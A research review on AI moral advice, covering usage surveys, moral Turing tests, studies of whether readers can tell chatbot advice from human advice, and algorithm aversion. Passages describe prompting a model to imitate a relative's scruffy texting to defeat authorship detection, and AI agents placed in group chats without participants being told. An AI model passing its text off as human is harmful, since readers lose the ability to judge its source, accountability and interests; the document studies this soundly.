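# AI moral advice that people cannot tell from human advice, and the risk of deferring to it without good reason

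## What is AI moral advice, and who asks for it?

AI moral advice is a recommendation from an AI system, with or without reasons, about what someone ought to do. People mostly know it from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to produce text. Before these chatbots existed, philosophers discussed the idea with purpose-built software in mind. Dietrich wrote in 2001 about machines that would take over moral decisions entirely, Savulescu and Maslen in 2015 about a program that would correct for its user's biases, and Lara and Deckers in 2020 about one that would question its user as Socrates might. The chatbots people now use for moral advice also draft emails and plan meals, so an AI moral adviser here means any AI system that people ask for moral advice, whether or not anyone built it for that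 purpose.

The everyday cases are small. For example, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a stranger online who would pay $300, and has to decide whether to keep the promise. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, took this dilemma from a psychological questionnaire and had GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in 2024, argue each side in four sentences. The model argued that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship, show reliability and bring more joy than the extra money could. It argued for selling to the stranger on the grounds that $300 was a fair market price, that the difference could pay for education, and that "your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move". Both replies are fluent and sound confident, although the model knew nothing about the uncle.

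### Reasons, deference and polish

Suppose a seller who was leaning towards the $300 reads the reply in favour of the promise and decides to keep her promise. She may have seen that the reasons are good. The reply mentions trust, she pictures telling her uncle that the deal is off, and she concludes from what she knows of him that a hundred dollars isn't worth breaking the promise. Landes and colleagues compare this to a friend who talks someone out of buying a downhill mountain bike by pointing out that the commute is five flat, paved miles. The buyer can see the point without judging the friend's expertise.

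Or she may have deferred. To defer is to give a judgment considerable weight because the adviser made it, and not because you see for yourself that the reasons for it are good. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases believe it because physicists say so, and they are right to. Deference also comes in degrees. The seller may have relied partly on the argument about trust and partly on the fact that ChatGPT reached that conclusion. Some philosophers use the word only when the adviser's word overrides every other reason or piece of evidence a person has. The looser sense is more useful here, since few people completely stop using their own judgment when they read a chatbot's reply.

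The seller may also have been persuaded because the reply was calm, well written and long, rather than by its reasons or any view of the adviser. Social psychologists have long distinguished thinking about an issue from reacting to "peripheral" cues, but they count an adviser's credibility among those cues, so they group deference with being swayed by good prose. The two should be treated separately, because deference can be justified if the adviser has earned it, while nothing comparable can justify being moved by length.

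Chatbots write a lot when they give advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation by live text chat, some with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. The chatbot also shared more facts and justified its recommendations far more often, so the extra words were not necessarily padding. Participants found its advice more convincing, but that result alone doesn't show whether they were responding to the extra reasons or the extra words.

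Separating these routes requires an experiment. If a researcher removes the reasons and leaves only the verdict, the advice should stop persuading people who were following the reasons but still persuade people who were deferring. Changing the name on the advice should affect people who defer, and adding words without adding reasons should affect people who are impressed by polish. Landes and colleagues used versions of the first two manipulations, though neither separates the routes perfectly. For example, a reader who sees only "keep your promise" can supply the missing reasons herself, and she would then seem to have deferred when she had thought it through.

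Deference can be reasonable, but it is unwarranted when it goes beyond what the adviser's reliability on the question, or the nature of the question, justifies. In the laptop case, a seller who accepts GPT-4o's prediction that her uncle will understand is relying on a forecast about a man the model had no information about. She might have better reason to rely on it about whether a spoken agreement to sell is binding where she lives. The nature of the question matters because many philosophers think there is something wrong with accepting a moral conclusion purely on someone else's word, even if that person is reliable. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so, in a way that it doesn't seem odd to believe a physicist about physics.

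### Why it matters who wrote the advice

Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that an AI is answering, but people who see the reply elsewhere may not. A cousin can paste a chatbot's reply into a family message, and an anonymous account can post one under a stranger's question on a forum. In one experiment, Landes and colleagues showed some participants GPT-4o's advice under the name of "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". A reader who believed that byline would have wrongly assumed that the advice came from a person who had studied for years and could defend it if challenged.

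A reader who cannot tell who wrote a piece of advice cannot judge the writer's experience, accountability or interests. An aunt who once broke a promise to a relative knows how the family reacted. She is also accountable, since she will hear about it if her advice turns out badly. Her interests are usually visible too, so if she wants the laptop for her own son, the seller can discount what she says. The company behind a chatbot also has interests, such as getting users to enjoy the conversation and come back, but a reader who thinks a friend wrote the text won't think to allow for them.

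How much this loss matters depends on how the reader uses the advice. Landes and colleagues point out that a reader who only weighs the reasons can learn from a good argument whoever offers it, even a person she has every cause to distrust. But ordinary advice is also full of claims the reader can't check. "Your uncle's gratitude will mean more to you than the money" is testimony when it comes from somebody who has been in that position, whereas from an LLM it is a generalisation drawn from other people's writing. The reader therefore has different evidence for the claim in each case, though it may be true in both.

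People can also mistake a human for a chatbot. Maier and colleagues promised their participants that the study involved no deception, and everyone who talked to the chatbot correctly believed that it was one. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they were talking to a human. Once fluent machine text is common, readers may mistake advice from a person with real experience for a chatbot's.

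### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the moral Turing test, a version of Alan Turing's test in which the conversation is limited to morality. A judge questions a hidden computer and a hidden human, and the computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from the human's. A computer that passes qualifies as morally intelligent on at least some definitions. Because a machine might discuss ethics well but behave badly, Allen and his co-authors also considered a variant in which the judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine.

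*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) points out that a machine can fail the identification test because its answers are too good. A reply about the laptop that is more patient and better organised than anything a busy relative would write reveals that a machine wrote it, which counts against the machine under the original rules. Allen and his co-authors therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides which set of answers is more moral instead of guessing who wrote each one. The machine passes if its answers are judged equal or better.

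A machine can fail the identification test and pass the comparative one with the same set of answers. Passing the identification test would mean that readers can mistake a chatbot's moral advice for a person's. Passing the comparative test would mean that they think well of the advice, which gives them a motive to follow it even when they know a chatbot wrote it.

Neither version of the test establishes that the advice is right. In 2016 Arnold and Scheutz rejected the whole approach, arguing that imitation cannot be the basis of moral agency; they saw "an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal". *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) quotes the objection and replies that the test may still be useful to people who only want machines to act in line with human values. Arnold and Scheutz seem right about agency, since a skilled liar could pass. Their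 objection matters less for advice, because the impression a text makes on readers is one of the things worth measuring. A more practical worry about the comparative version is that its result depends on who supplied the human answers, since a bored survey participant's advice is easier to improve on than a thoughtful friend's.

For more than two decades, the proposal went mostly untested. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* presents the first trial using an LLM and reports no known earlier systematic trial of either version.

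### How many people ask, and how many say they follow

There is good data on how many people ask AI for personal advice, but much poorer data on moral advice. In July 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 2,189 online British adults aged 16 to 75 what they had ever used AI tools for. *Public opinion towards AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 18% had used them for advice about personal problems, 9% as they would use a therapist or counsellor, and 7% for advice about romance. Seventy per cent chose none of the options or didn't know. The list had no option for moral questions, so the laptop seller would presumably have chosen "personal problems" or nothing.

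Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Among people who used LLMs at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. The question gave relationship problems and important decisions as examples. A quarter used them for deep conversation. The examples of deep conversation included "religion and morality" as well as politics and music, but people can exchange thoughts about morality without asking what to do.

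Weekly users made up about 68% of that sample, so the 31% is roughly a fifth of all respondents, close to the Ipsos figure. That agreement may not hold for the UK public, because the respondents came from an online research panel. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that only 35% of the UK public used LLMs every week, and 31% of that group would be about one adult in nine.

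Company records count conversations instead of people. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The study sorted those conversations into nine domains, including ethics. The four largest were health, careers, relationships and personal finance, which together made up 76%. Finance was the smallest of the four at 11%, so ethics accounted for less than 11% of the guidance conversations and well under 1% of all conversations.

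That sounds negligible, but it is probably an undercount. Each conversation went into a single domain according to its most prominent topic, and a question about a laptop, an uncle and a hundred dollars could easily end up under relationships or finance. People rarely announce that they have a moral question. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, describe a man who has quarrelled with his sister-in-law because he wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, and who wants to know whether he was in the wrong. They treat "who was wrong?" as a distinct kind of request, and argue that whoever makes it is already treating the chatbot as something able to judge. (They allow that this assumes people talk to chatbots by the same rules as they talk to each other.)

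Ayad and Mitra sent 690 simulated requests of this kind to four models, and none refused outright. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two of Meta's Llama models more often discussed the quarrel without giving a verdict. So people may get a good deal of moral advice in conversations that a survey or a classifier would label as family trouble.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, is one of the few studies to ask specifically about moral advice. In March and September 2025, they asked 695 American adults how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in the two samples. A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources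 accounted for most of this link. The survey can't establish causation, but it is evidence against the idea that the typical asker has nobody else to turn to.

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a matter of health, career or relationships, and a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice.

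In the control group, GPT-4o gave suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of participants said they had followed them, about 16 percentage points fewer than in the group that received personal advice. These rates are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. For advice about relationships, the topic closest to morality, the rate was 70.5%, compared with 73% for health and 64.8% for careers.

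A person can follow advice without deferring to it, because she may see for herself that it is good. But one result suggests that people were not weighing the advice very carefully. Luettgau and colleagues used an LLM to grade how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming each recommended action was, and found no reliable difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had done what GPT-4o recommended.

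## Can people tell AI moral advice from human advice?

A reader who comes across a chatbot's reply in a family message or on a forum has only the text to judge by. Experiments on whether the text is enough to tell AI advice from human advice have produced three findings that are easy to confuse. In some experiments, readers cannot identify which answer a machine wrote. In others, they rate the machine's answer and the human's as equally good, or they prefer the machine's.

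None of these implies the others. A person can like tea and coffee equally and always tell them apart, and a reader can prefer one of two answers without knowing that a machine wrote it. A steady preference is even evidence against one kind of indistinguishability, because if readers could see no difference between two sets of answers, their choices would split evenly.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

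In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues ran the comparative and the identification test on the same people. They surveyed 299 American adults and kept 286 in the analysis. Participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a pool of 68 students. The passages gave verdicts with reasons rather than advice to somebody facing a decision, and several of the verdicts were easy to reach.

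The first half of the study did not mention AI. For each of ten qualities, participants chose one passage from a pair or said they had no preference. They tended to pick GPT-4's passage as the more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and they agreed with it more. GPT-4 and the student scored about the same on compassion, emotion and bias. The widest gap was on intelligence, where out of ten pairs the average participant chose GPT-4's passage about three more times than the student's. On virtue, the difference was about one.

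The researchers then asked who had written the passages. The options were school pupils, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students, or another source that participants could name, and only seven people named a machine. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. GPT-4, which had passed the comparative test, failed this identification test. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, ranging from 58% on the hardest pair to 82% on the easiest, and four in five were right more than half the time.

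Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed better. That is plausible, since participants had rated them higher before they knew about the chatbot. But if quality were the main clue, participants should have been better at spotting GPT-4 on the moral wrongs, where they preferred its answers more strongly than on the breaches of convention. They were instead slightly better at spotting it on the breaches of convention.

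When participants explained how the two kinds of passage differed, 70% named word choice, 70% named length, and 58% named how emotional the passage was. People are not always right about what guided their judgments, but GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer, even though the researchers had capped their length. Ordinary differences in style therefore probably explain much of how participants told the passages apart.

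### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against newspaper columnists

AI advice may easily beat a student's paragraph, so several researchers compared it with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral guidance from AI and from humans in two studies published in 2025. In the first, The Decoder reports, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral questions as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants, and agreed with them more often, though the differences were small. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas. GPT-4o scored higher for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, and the two were level on nuance. Both studies measured which answers people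 preferred, and a rater could have given the same scores whether or not she had guessed which answers came from the AI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that such ratings are a good measure of quality. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that a crowd worker who reads quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He is right that popularity with hurried readers doesn't make advice correct, but hurried readers also take advice from chatbots, and their preferences affect whether they follow it.

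Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly met the objection by recruiting some raters whose work involves ethics. Their pilot, from autumn 2023, used 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have been trained on Appiah's replies. The raters were 100 people from an online panel, 69 MBA students, and 17 clergy and academics. None of them knew who had written which answer. Some saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7, and others saw both and chose the more useful.

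The ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly, and the margin of error makes a true gap of more than half a point unlikely. When raters chose directly between the two, they significantly favored GPT-4's advice, picking it 57% of the time. Most of this preference came from the online panel, which chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time. The MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

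The expert figure is weak evidence on its own because only 11 experts made direct choices. With a sample that small, experts in general might choose GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the time. Nothing in the pilot suggests that expertise makes people reject the AI's advice, but the pilot is too small to show that experts like it as much as Appiah's.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own outlet, reported that groups who saw both answers "could not tell the difference" between them. The paper describes no attempt by participants to identify the source, though that phrase suggests one. Participants judged usefulness, then answered questions about themselves and about how well they knew AI software and the column. The pilot found equal ratings and a modest preference. The same article is more accurate when it says that the experts could not tell whether the AI's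 advice was more or less useful than Appiah's.

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers could identify the source of advice. They took 50 questions from ten newspaper and online columns, including The Ethicist, and had GPT-4 answer each one with no instructions about tone. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, and said which answer was better on several counts. Only then did they learn that a computer had written one of the answers, and 54% correctly picked which one, which is not reliably better than guessing. Participants had clearly preferred GPT-4's answers as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. Aharoni's participants also preferred the AI's answers, but they could identify them.

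Both studies used GPT-4 in its ordinary voice, so something else must explain the gap between 54% and 71%. One possible explanation is who wrote the human advice. Columnists write fluent prose, so readers who assume that the more polished answer is the machine's will often pick the columnist's. Practice may also matter, because Howe's participants judged one pair once, while Aharoni's went through ten pairs twice and could have noticed that one passage in each pair always followed the same pattern. Neither study can separate these explanations.

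A study of psychological advice gives some support to the first explanation. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians could not tell GPT-4's replies from those of the experts who wrote for a Swedish newspaper's advice column. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) gives the number of clinicians as 45. Here too, the human advisers were practised at writing for the public.

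### Is it only style?

Readers who prefer the AI's answers may simply like how it writes. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, raises this objection. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's passages were longer than the students', and participants described them as more rational and less emotional. An answer can look thoughtful because it is long and orderly, even when its moral reasoning is no better than a student's.

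Length alone cannot explain why participants preferred GPT-4's advice. In their first survey, Howe and colleagues set no length limit for GPT-4, and its answers averaged 281 words, compared with 142 for the columnists'. In a second survey with another 400 people, they told it to keep each answer within the length of the columnist's, which reduced its average to 143 words. Participants still preferred its answers on every measure, and 49% of them identified the computer's answer, about the rate expected from guessing.

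Voice is harder to match. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model so that differences in writing style would not drive the ratings, and the preference in direct choices remained. An interview published by Knowledge at Wharton instead describes a prompt meant to stop GPT-4 from mimicking the columnist, but the paper's account is more specific and fits Terwiesch's remark to Scientific American that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Even with the voice matched, the quality of the writing could still have affected the ratings. GPT-4 may have written smoother sentences than Appiah while imitating him, and Meincke and colleagues concede that their raters judged the substance and the delivery together.

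In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) made the AI write worse. They collected yes-or-no judgments with short justifications from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The 60 scenarios ranged from whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer to whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. New participants then read the responses one at a time, said whether they agreed, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. They were paid a small amount for every correct guess.

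With the models' ordinary text, participants agreed more with the humans on trivial questions and more with the AI on the most wrenching dilemmas, where the person must do the harm directly. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 real human answers to imitate and had it rewrite the davinci-002 answers in simple language, using one or two sentences of under 120 characters and occasional spelling mistakes. After this change, participants no longer agreed more with the AI on the wrenching dilemmas.

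This result supports the style objection less strongly than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, the advantage had been statistically significant only for davinci-003, and the rewritten answers came from davinci-002, so there may have been little advantage to remove. Second, cutting a moral argument to 120 characters removes some of the argument, so if readers liked the shortened answers less, they may have missed the reasons rather than the polish. Garcia and colleagues also found that length and typos did not predict whether a reader agreed with a response, which is evidence against the view that surface features drive agreement.

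Length does not explain the preference, and copying a columnist's format doesn't remove it, but fluency might still explain much of it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the pilot's result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. The second explanation is about content, since it suggests that the advice may please many people because it stays close to what they already think. Separating the effects of fluency and content would take an experiment that varies only how well the human and AI answers are written and keeps their reasons the same.

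### The cues people use, and how a prompt removes them

Style has a clearer effect on guesses about authorship. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71% when it was the newer davinci-003. They took short answers, typos and the word "I" as signs of a human. They also noticed that the models often repeated the wording of the question ("it is not appropriate to...") and used connecting words such as "additionally". These were sound clues, because the models did write longer, cleaner and more impersonal answers than people.

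Stylistic clues like these work only while the model writes in its default voice. In the example of the seller who has promised a laptop to her uncle, a cousin writes, "keep it with your uncle tbh, you already said yes", while a chatbot with no special instructions writes that honouring the agreement demonstrates reliability and, additionally, strengthens family trust. A rater who always picks the better-written answer as the AI's will be right here, and perhaps in eight out of ten similar pairs.

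Suppose someone tells the model to write like a relative typing on a phone, and it produces "honestly id stick with your uncle, a deals a deal". Both answers are now equally scruffy, so the rater can't identify the AI's answer by picking the better-written one, and she is right only about five times in ten. If the human answer comes from a newspaper columnist, her rule will be wrong nearly every time, because the better-written answer is now the human's.

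Rewriting davinci-002's answers reduced detection to below 60%, much as this example would lead us to expect, though it stayed above chance. The rewritten answers had as many typos as the human ones, yet participants still treated typos as a sign of a human author. The rewriting had not targeted the first person, and participants could still use "I" to identify human answers. They also associated talk of saving and sacrificing lives with the AI, correctly so in the rewritten set. A more careful prompt could presumably remove some of these clues as well.

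GPT-4 was not told to pass as a person in the studies by Aharoni and by Howe. The identification rates in these studies therefore apply to cases where someone pastes in a chatbot's ordinary reply, and they may overstate how well people would identify AI advice from a sender who wants to hide its source.

### Newer models, live conversation and advice that someone passes on

Those identification tests used GPT-4 or older models. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, though on advice about self-discipline rather than morality. It took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum and compared the models' replies with two well-rated human replies to each request. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. They ranked the AI replies higher than the human ones. At the end, they marked the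 replies they thought an AI had written. They marked both models' replies far more often than the human replies, and GPT-4o's somewhat more often than GPT-5's, but they also marked about one in five of the human replies.

GPT-5 was therefore somewhat harder to detect than GPT-4o, but people could still tell both from a Reddit comment. Newer models are not always harder to detect. Of the two GPT-3.5 models that Garcia and colleagues tested, the newer one was, if anything, easier to detect.

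People can have trouble recognising AI systems built to blend in. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 786 people into live text chats in groups of three, without telling them beforehand that one or two members might be AI agents. The groups worked on a creative task, a survival puzzle or an ethical dilemma. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They called the AI agents AI in 32% of judgments and the humans AI in 28%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the ethical dilemma, participants showed no sign of being able to tell them apart.

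In groups of one AI and two humans, a statistical model picked out the AI 95% of the time using features of the messages, such as the range of vocabulary and the share of small grammatical words. People instead became suspicious of fast replies and messages that felt scripted, which were poor guides to which participant was the AI.

These agents were teammates, not advisers, and each chat was a single session. Aharoni and colleagues had expected conversation to give people more chances to spot a machine, and it still might if someone talked with an adviser over several weeks. The laptop seller could ask whether her adviser had ever let a relative down, then ask again a month later to see if the story had changed. She might catch a chatbot that way, or the chatbot might repeat a made-up story consistently. None of these experiments tested a long private conversation about a moral problem.

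None of these studies tested advice that a person passes on. Participants compared anonymous texts, usually after a warning that a machine had written some of them. When a cousin sends AI-written advice, the reader is likely to assume that the cousin wrote it. Without a warning, people may not even consider that a machine could be the source. Only seven of 286 participants thought of a machine before Aharoni and colleagues mentioned it. Those participants rarely used chatbots, and readers today may be warier.

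A cousin can also edit a chatbot's reply before sending it, perhaps trimming it and adding a line about the uncle's temper. The closest evidence is a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which tested the reverse case of human advice edited by AI. An AI revised the top Reddit replies with the aim of keeping each writer's voice. The replies grew from about 113 words to 317, but 49 new raters still flagged them as AI less often than revised replies that GPT-4o had originally written, and ranked them best overall.

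## Do people trust moral advice less when it comes from an AI?

Most readers in those experiments did not know who had written the advice they were rating. When people know that the adviser is an AI, they usually say they trust it less than a human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human source to an algorithm even when the algorithm's output is as good or better. They first found it with forecasts and statistical predictions. Myers and Everett (2025) recount in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

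Researchers can test whether people trust moral advice less when it comes from an AI by giving them the same advice and changing only whether it is labeled as coming from a human or an AI. If people do trust the AI less, they aren't necessarily making a mistake. Researchers can check a forecast against what happened and show that someone was wrong to ignore the better forecaster, but moral dilemmas rarely have an answer that everyone accepts.

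Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish four senses of "trust": thinking an adviser competent, thinking it well-meaning, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. Some philosophers object that nobody can really trust a machine, because trust depends on the other party's good will. Ordinary speakers don't seem to share this objection. In a preprint cited by Everett and colleagues, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

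### The same advice from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people in the UK, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first study, 1,008 people read dilemmas and said what they thought should be done. In one dilemma, a group is hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding the group. Participants then read a recommendation. Half were told it came from human experts, and half were told it came from "artificial moral advisors". The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and gave the same justifications for both kinds of adviser.

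Participants trusted the AI less than the human. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame somebody more for following its advice. The second study, with 1,030 people and some new dilemmas, repeated all three results. The difference in trust was about 0.3 on a standardised scale, which Myers and Everett treat as a small to medium effect. People still tended to rate the AI above the midpoint for trustworthiness.

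Participants who agreed with the AI still had reservations about it. In both studies, people who agreed with a human adviser expected to agree with that adviser again on a different problem. Agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way. Myers and Everett conclude that people are more inclined to see good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

These studies measured AI's reputation as a moral adviser more than people's experience of using a chatbot. Myers and Everett avoided making the adviser look like ChatGPT, and participants saw only a short description of it and a one-sentence justification. The human adviser was an expert with extensive training, which is a demanding comparison for the AI. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) examined trust in general and found that people in China and the US trusted AI less than those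 close to them but more than people more distant from them. If the same holds for moral advice, the laptop seller might trust her aunt over ChatGPT, and ChatGPT over a stranger on a forum.

### Utilitarian advice and the reputation of machines

Myers and Everett also varied the kind of advice. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, counting everyone's interests equally. Rule-based advice, which philosophers call deontological, is grounded in duties and rights that can make an act wrong even when it would do more good. A rule-based adviser might tell the laptop seller to keep her promise because she made it. A utilitarian adviser would weigh the good the extra $100 could do against the harm of breaking the promise, and might still tell her to keep it.

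In dilemmas where killing one person is the means of saving the others, such as the baby dilemma, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less than rule-based ones, whether the advisers were human or AI. Participants trusted the utilitarian advisers more in other dilemmas, where the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

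Much of this pattern arose because people trusted advisers who agreed with them. About 70% of participants favoured the utilitarian option when the death was a side effect, compared with 42% when it was the means. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study included choices in which nobody had to be killed. In one, a woman has planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. The utilitarian adviser recommended building the houses, and the rule-based adviser recommended staying with her mother. Participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less in these dilemmas too, but whether they agreed with the advice accounted for the difference. Two-thirds of their own judgments had favoured the person closer to home. After adjustment for agreement,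 distrust remained only towards advisers who would harm one person to help others.

Even that result may depend on the dilemmas used. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) points out that earlier research on human judges had used a narrow set of cases and had not tested, for instance, whether it matters that the harm is fatal. Few people ask a chatbot whether to smother a baby, so the result may not hold for the questions they do ask.

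People also expect machines to be utilitarian. In the second study, rule-based advice surprised participants more when it came from an AI. The fourth study asked 377 people about a man who can stop a bomb from killing five others only by killing a randomly chosen colleague. Four unlabelled advisers responded to three versions of the case. One recommended the killing in every version, one in none, one only when about a thousand lives were at stake, and one only when the man was replaced by a woman.

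The researchers then told participants that at least one adviser was an AI. When asked which was most likely to be the AI, 48.5% chose the adviser that always recommended killing, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When asked which was most likely to be the human, the largest share, 38.2%, chose the adviser that never recommended killing. Participants also trusted this adviser most, ahead of the one that changed its advice to save a thousand people.

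The third study, with 189 people, had no adviser that always recommended killing. Participants thought the adviser most likely to be an AI was an erratic one, which approved of smothering the baby with a pillow but not with a hand. People therefore seem to imagine AI moral advisers in at least two unflattering ways, as coldly consistent or as prone to glitches.

Myers and Everett suggest that people may be averse to moral machines partly because they expect them to be utilitarian. Their results support this only in part. If this expectation were the main problem, rule-based advice from the AI should have closed most of the gap in trust between it and the human adviser. But in the main analyses of both studies, the gap did not reliably depend on the kind of advice. In the second study's harm dilemmas, after the adjustment for agreement, utilitarian advice reduced trust in human advisers more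 than trust in the AI, so the gap was wider when both gave rule-based advice. The expectation could still matter if people treat a single rule-based answer from an AI as a fluke.

### Twelve countries

All of those participants lived in the UK. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a summary of a later experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports the same two preferences. People generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice. According to the summary, the preference for humans was especially strong when the advice was utilitarian. That differs from the British result, so it remains unclear whether utilitarian advice harms an AI's reputation more than a human's.

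The summary gives a single pattern for all 12 countries, but people in some of them may trust the two advisers equally. General trust in AI varies a lot between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review in which average trust, on a 0–100 scale, ranged from about 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Germany and Japan were also near the lower end, Singapore and Iraq near the higher end, and the US and Canada in between.

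Those scores cover many kinds of AI systems, and people in different countries may use rating scales differently. The scores also can't show where algorithm aversion is weakest, because a Malaysian who gives AI a high score may give human advisers an even higher one.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study that asked about both human and AI advisers, with participants from India and from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The two samples differed most on the advisers' ability, where Indian participants put more trust in humans and OECD participants put more in AI. Neither sample showed much preference between human and AI experts when asked whose advice they would rely on.

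### Choosing between a human and ChatGPT

Participants in a second study by Meincke and colleagues could read full replies from a real chatbot. The study used the same 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist as the researchers' pilot, with the answers by Appiah and GPT-4. A journal accepted the plan before the experiment began. The researchers divided 642 people from an online panel into three groups, and each person considered up to five dilemmas.

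| What the group saw | What the group had to choose | Choices for the human | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The adviser they would prefer, a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with labels | The more useful advice | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without labels | The more useful advice | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The percentages count choices, not people. Both steps were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for the first and p = 0.005 for the second).

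The drop at the first step fits Meincke and colleagues' prediction that people would lose most of their aversion once they saw how good the advice was, but the two groups answered different questions. The first group chose an adviser, while the second chose a piece of text. The laptop seller could think that ChatGPT wrote the more useful reply and still want to talk to a person, perhaps because a person would understand what it is like to disappoint a relative. Without changing her mind, she would be among the 72.6% in the first group but not among the 53.2% in the second. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain some of the drop, but their experiment can't show how much.

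The second step is a cleaner comparison because both groups saw identical answers and responded to the same question. Adding labels moved about seven choices in a hundred from the AI to the human. Ratings also shifted toward the human. Participants who saw labels rated the expert's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't rated it 0.11 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

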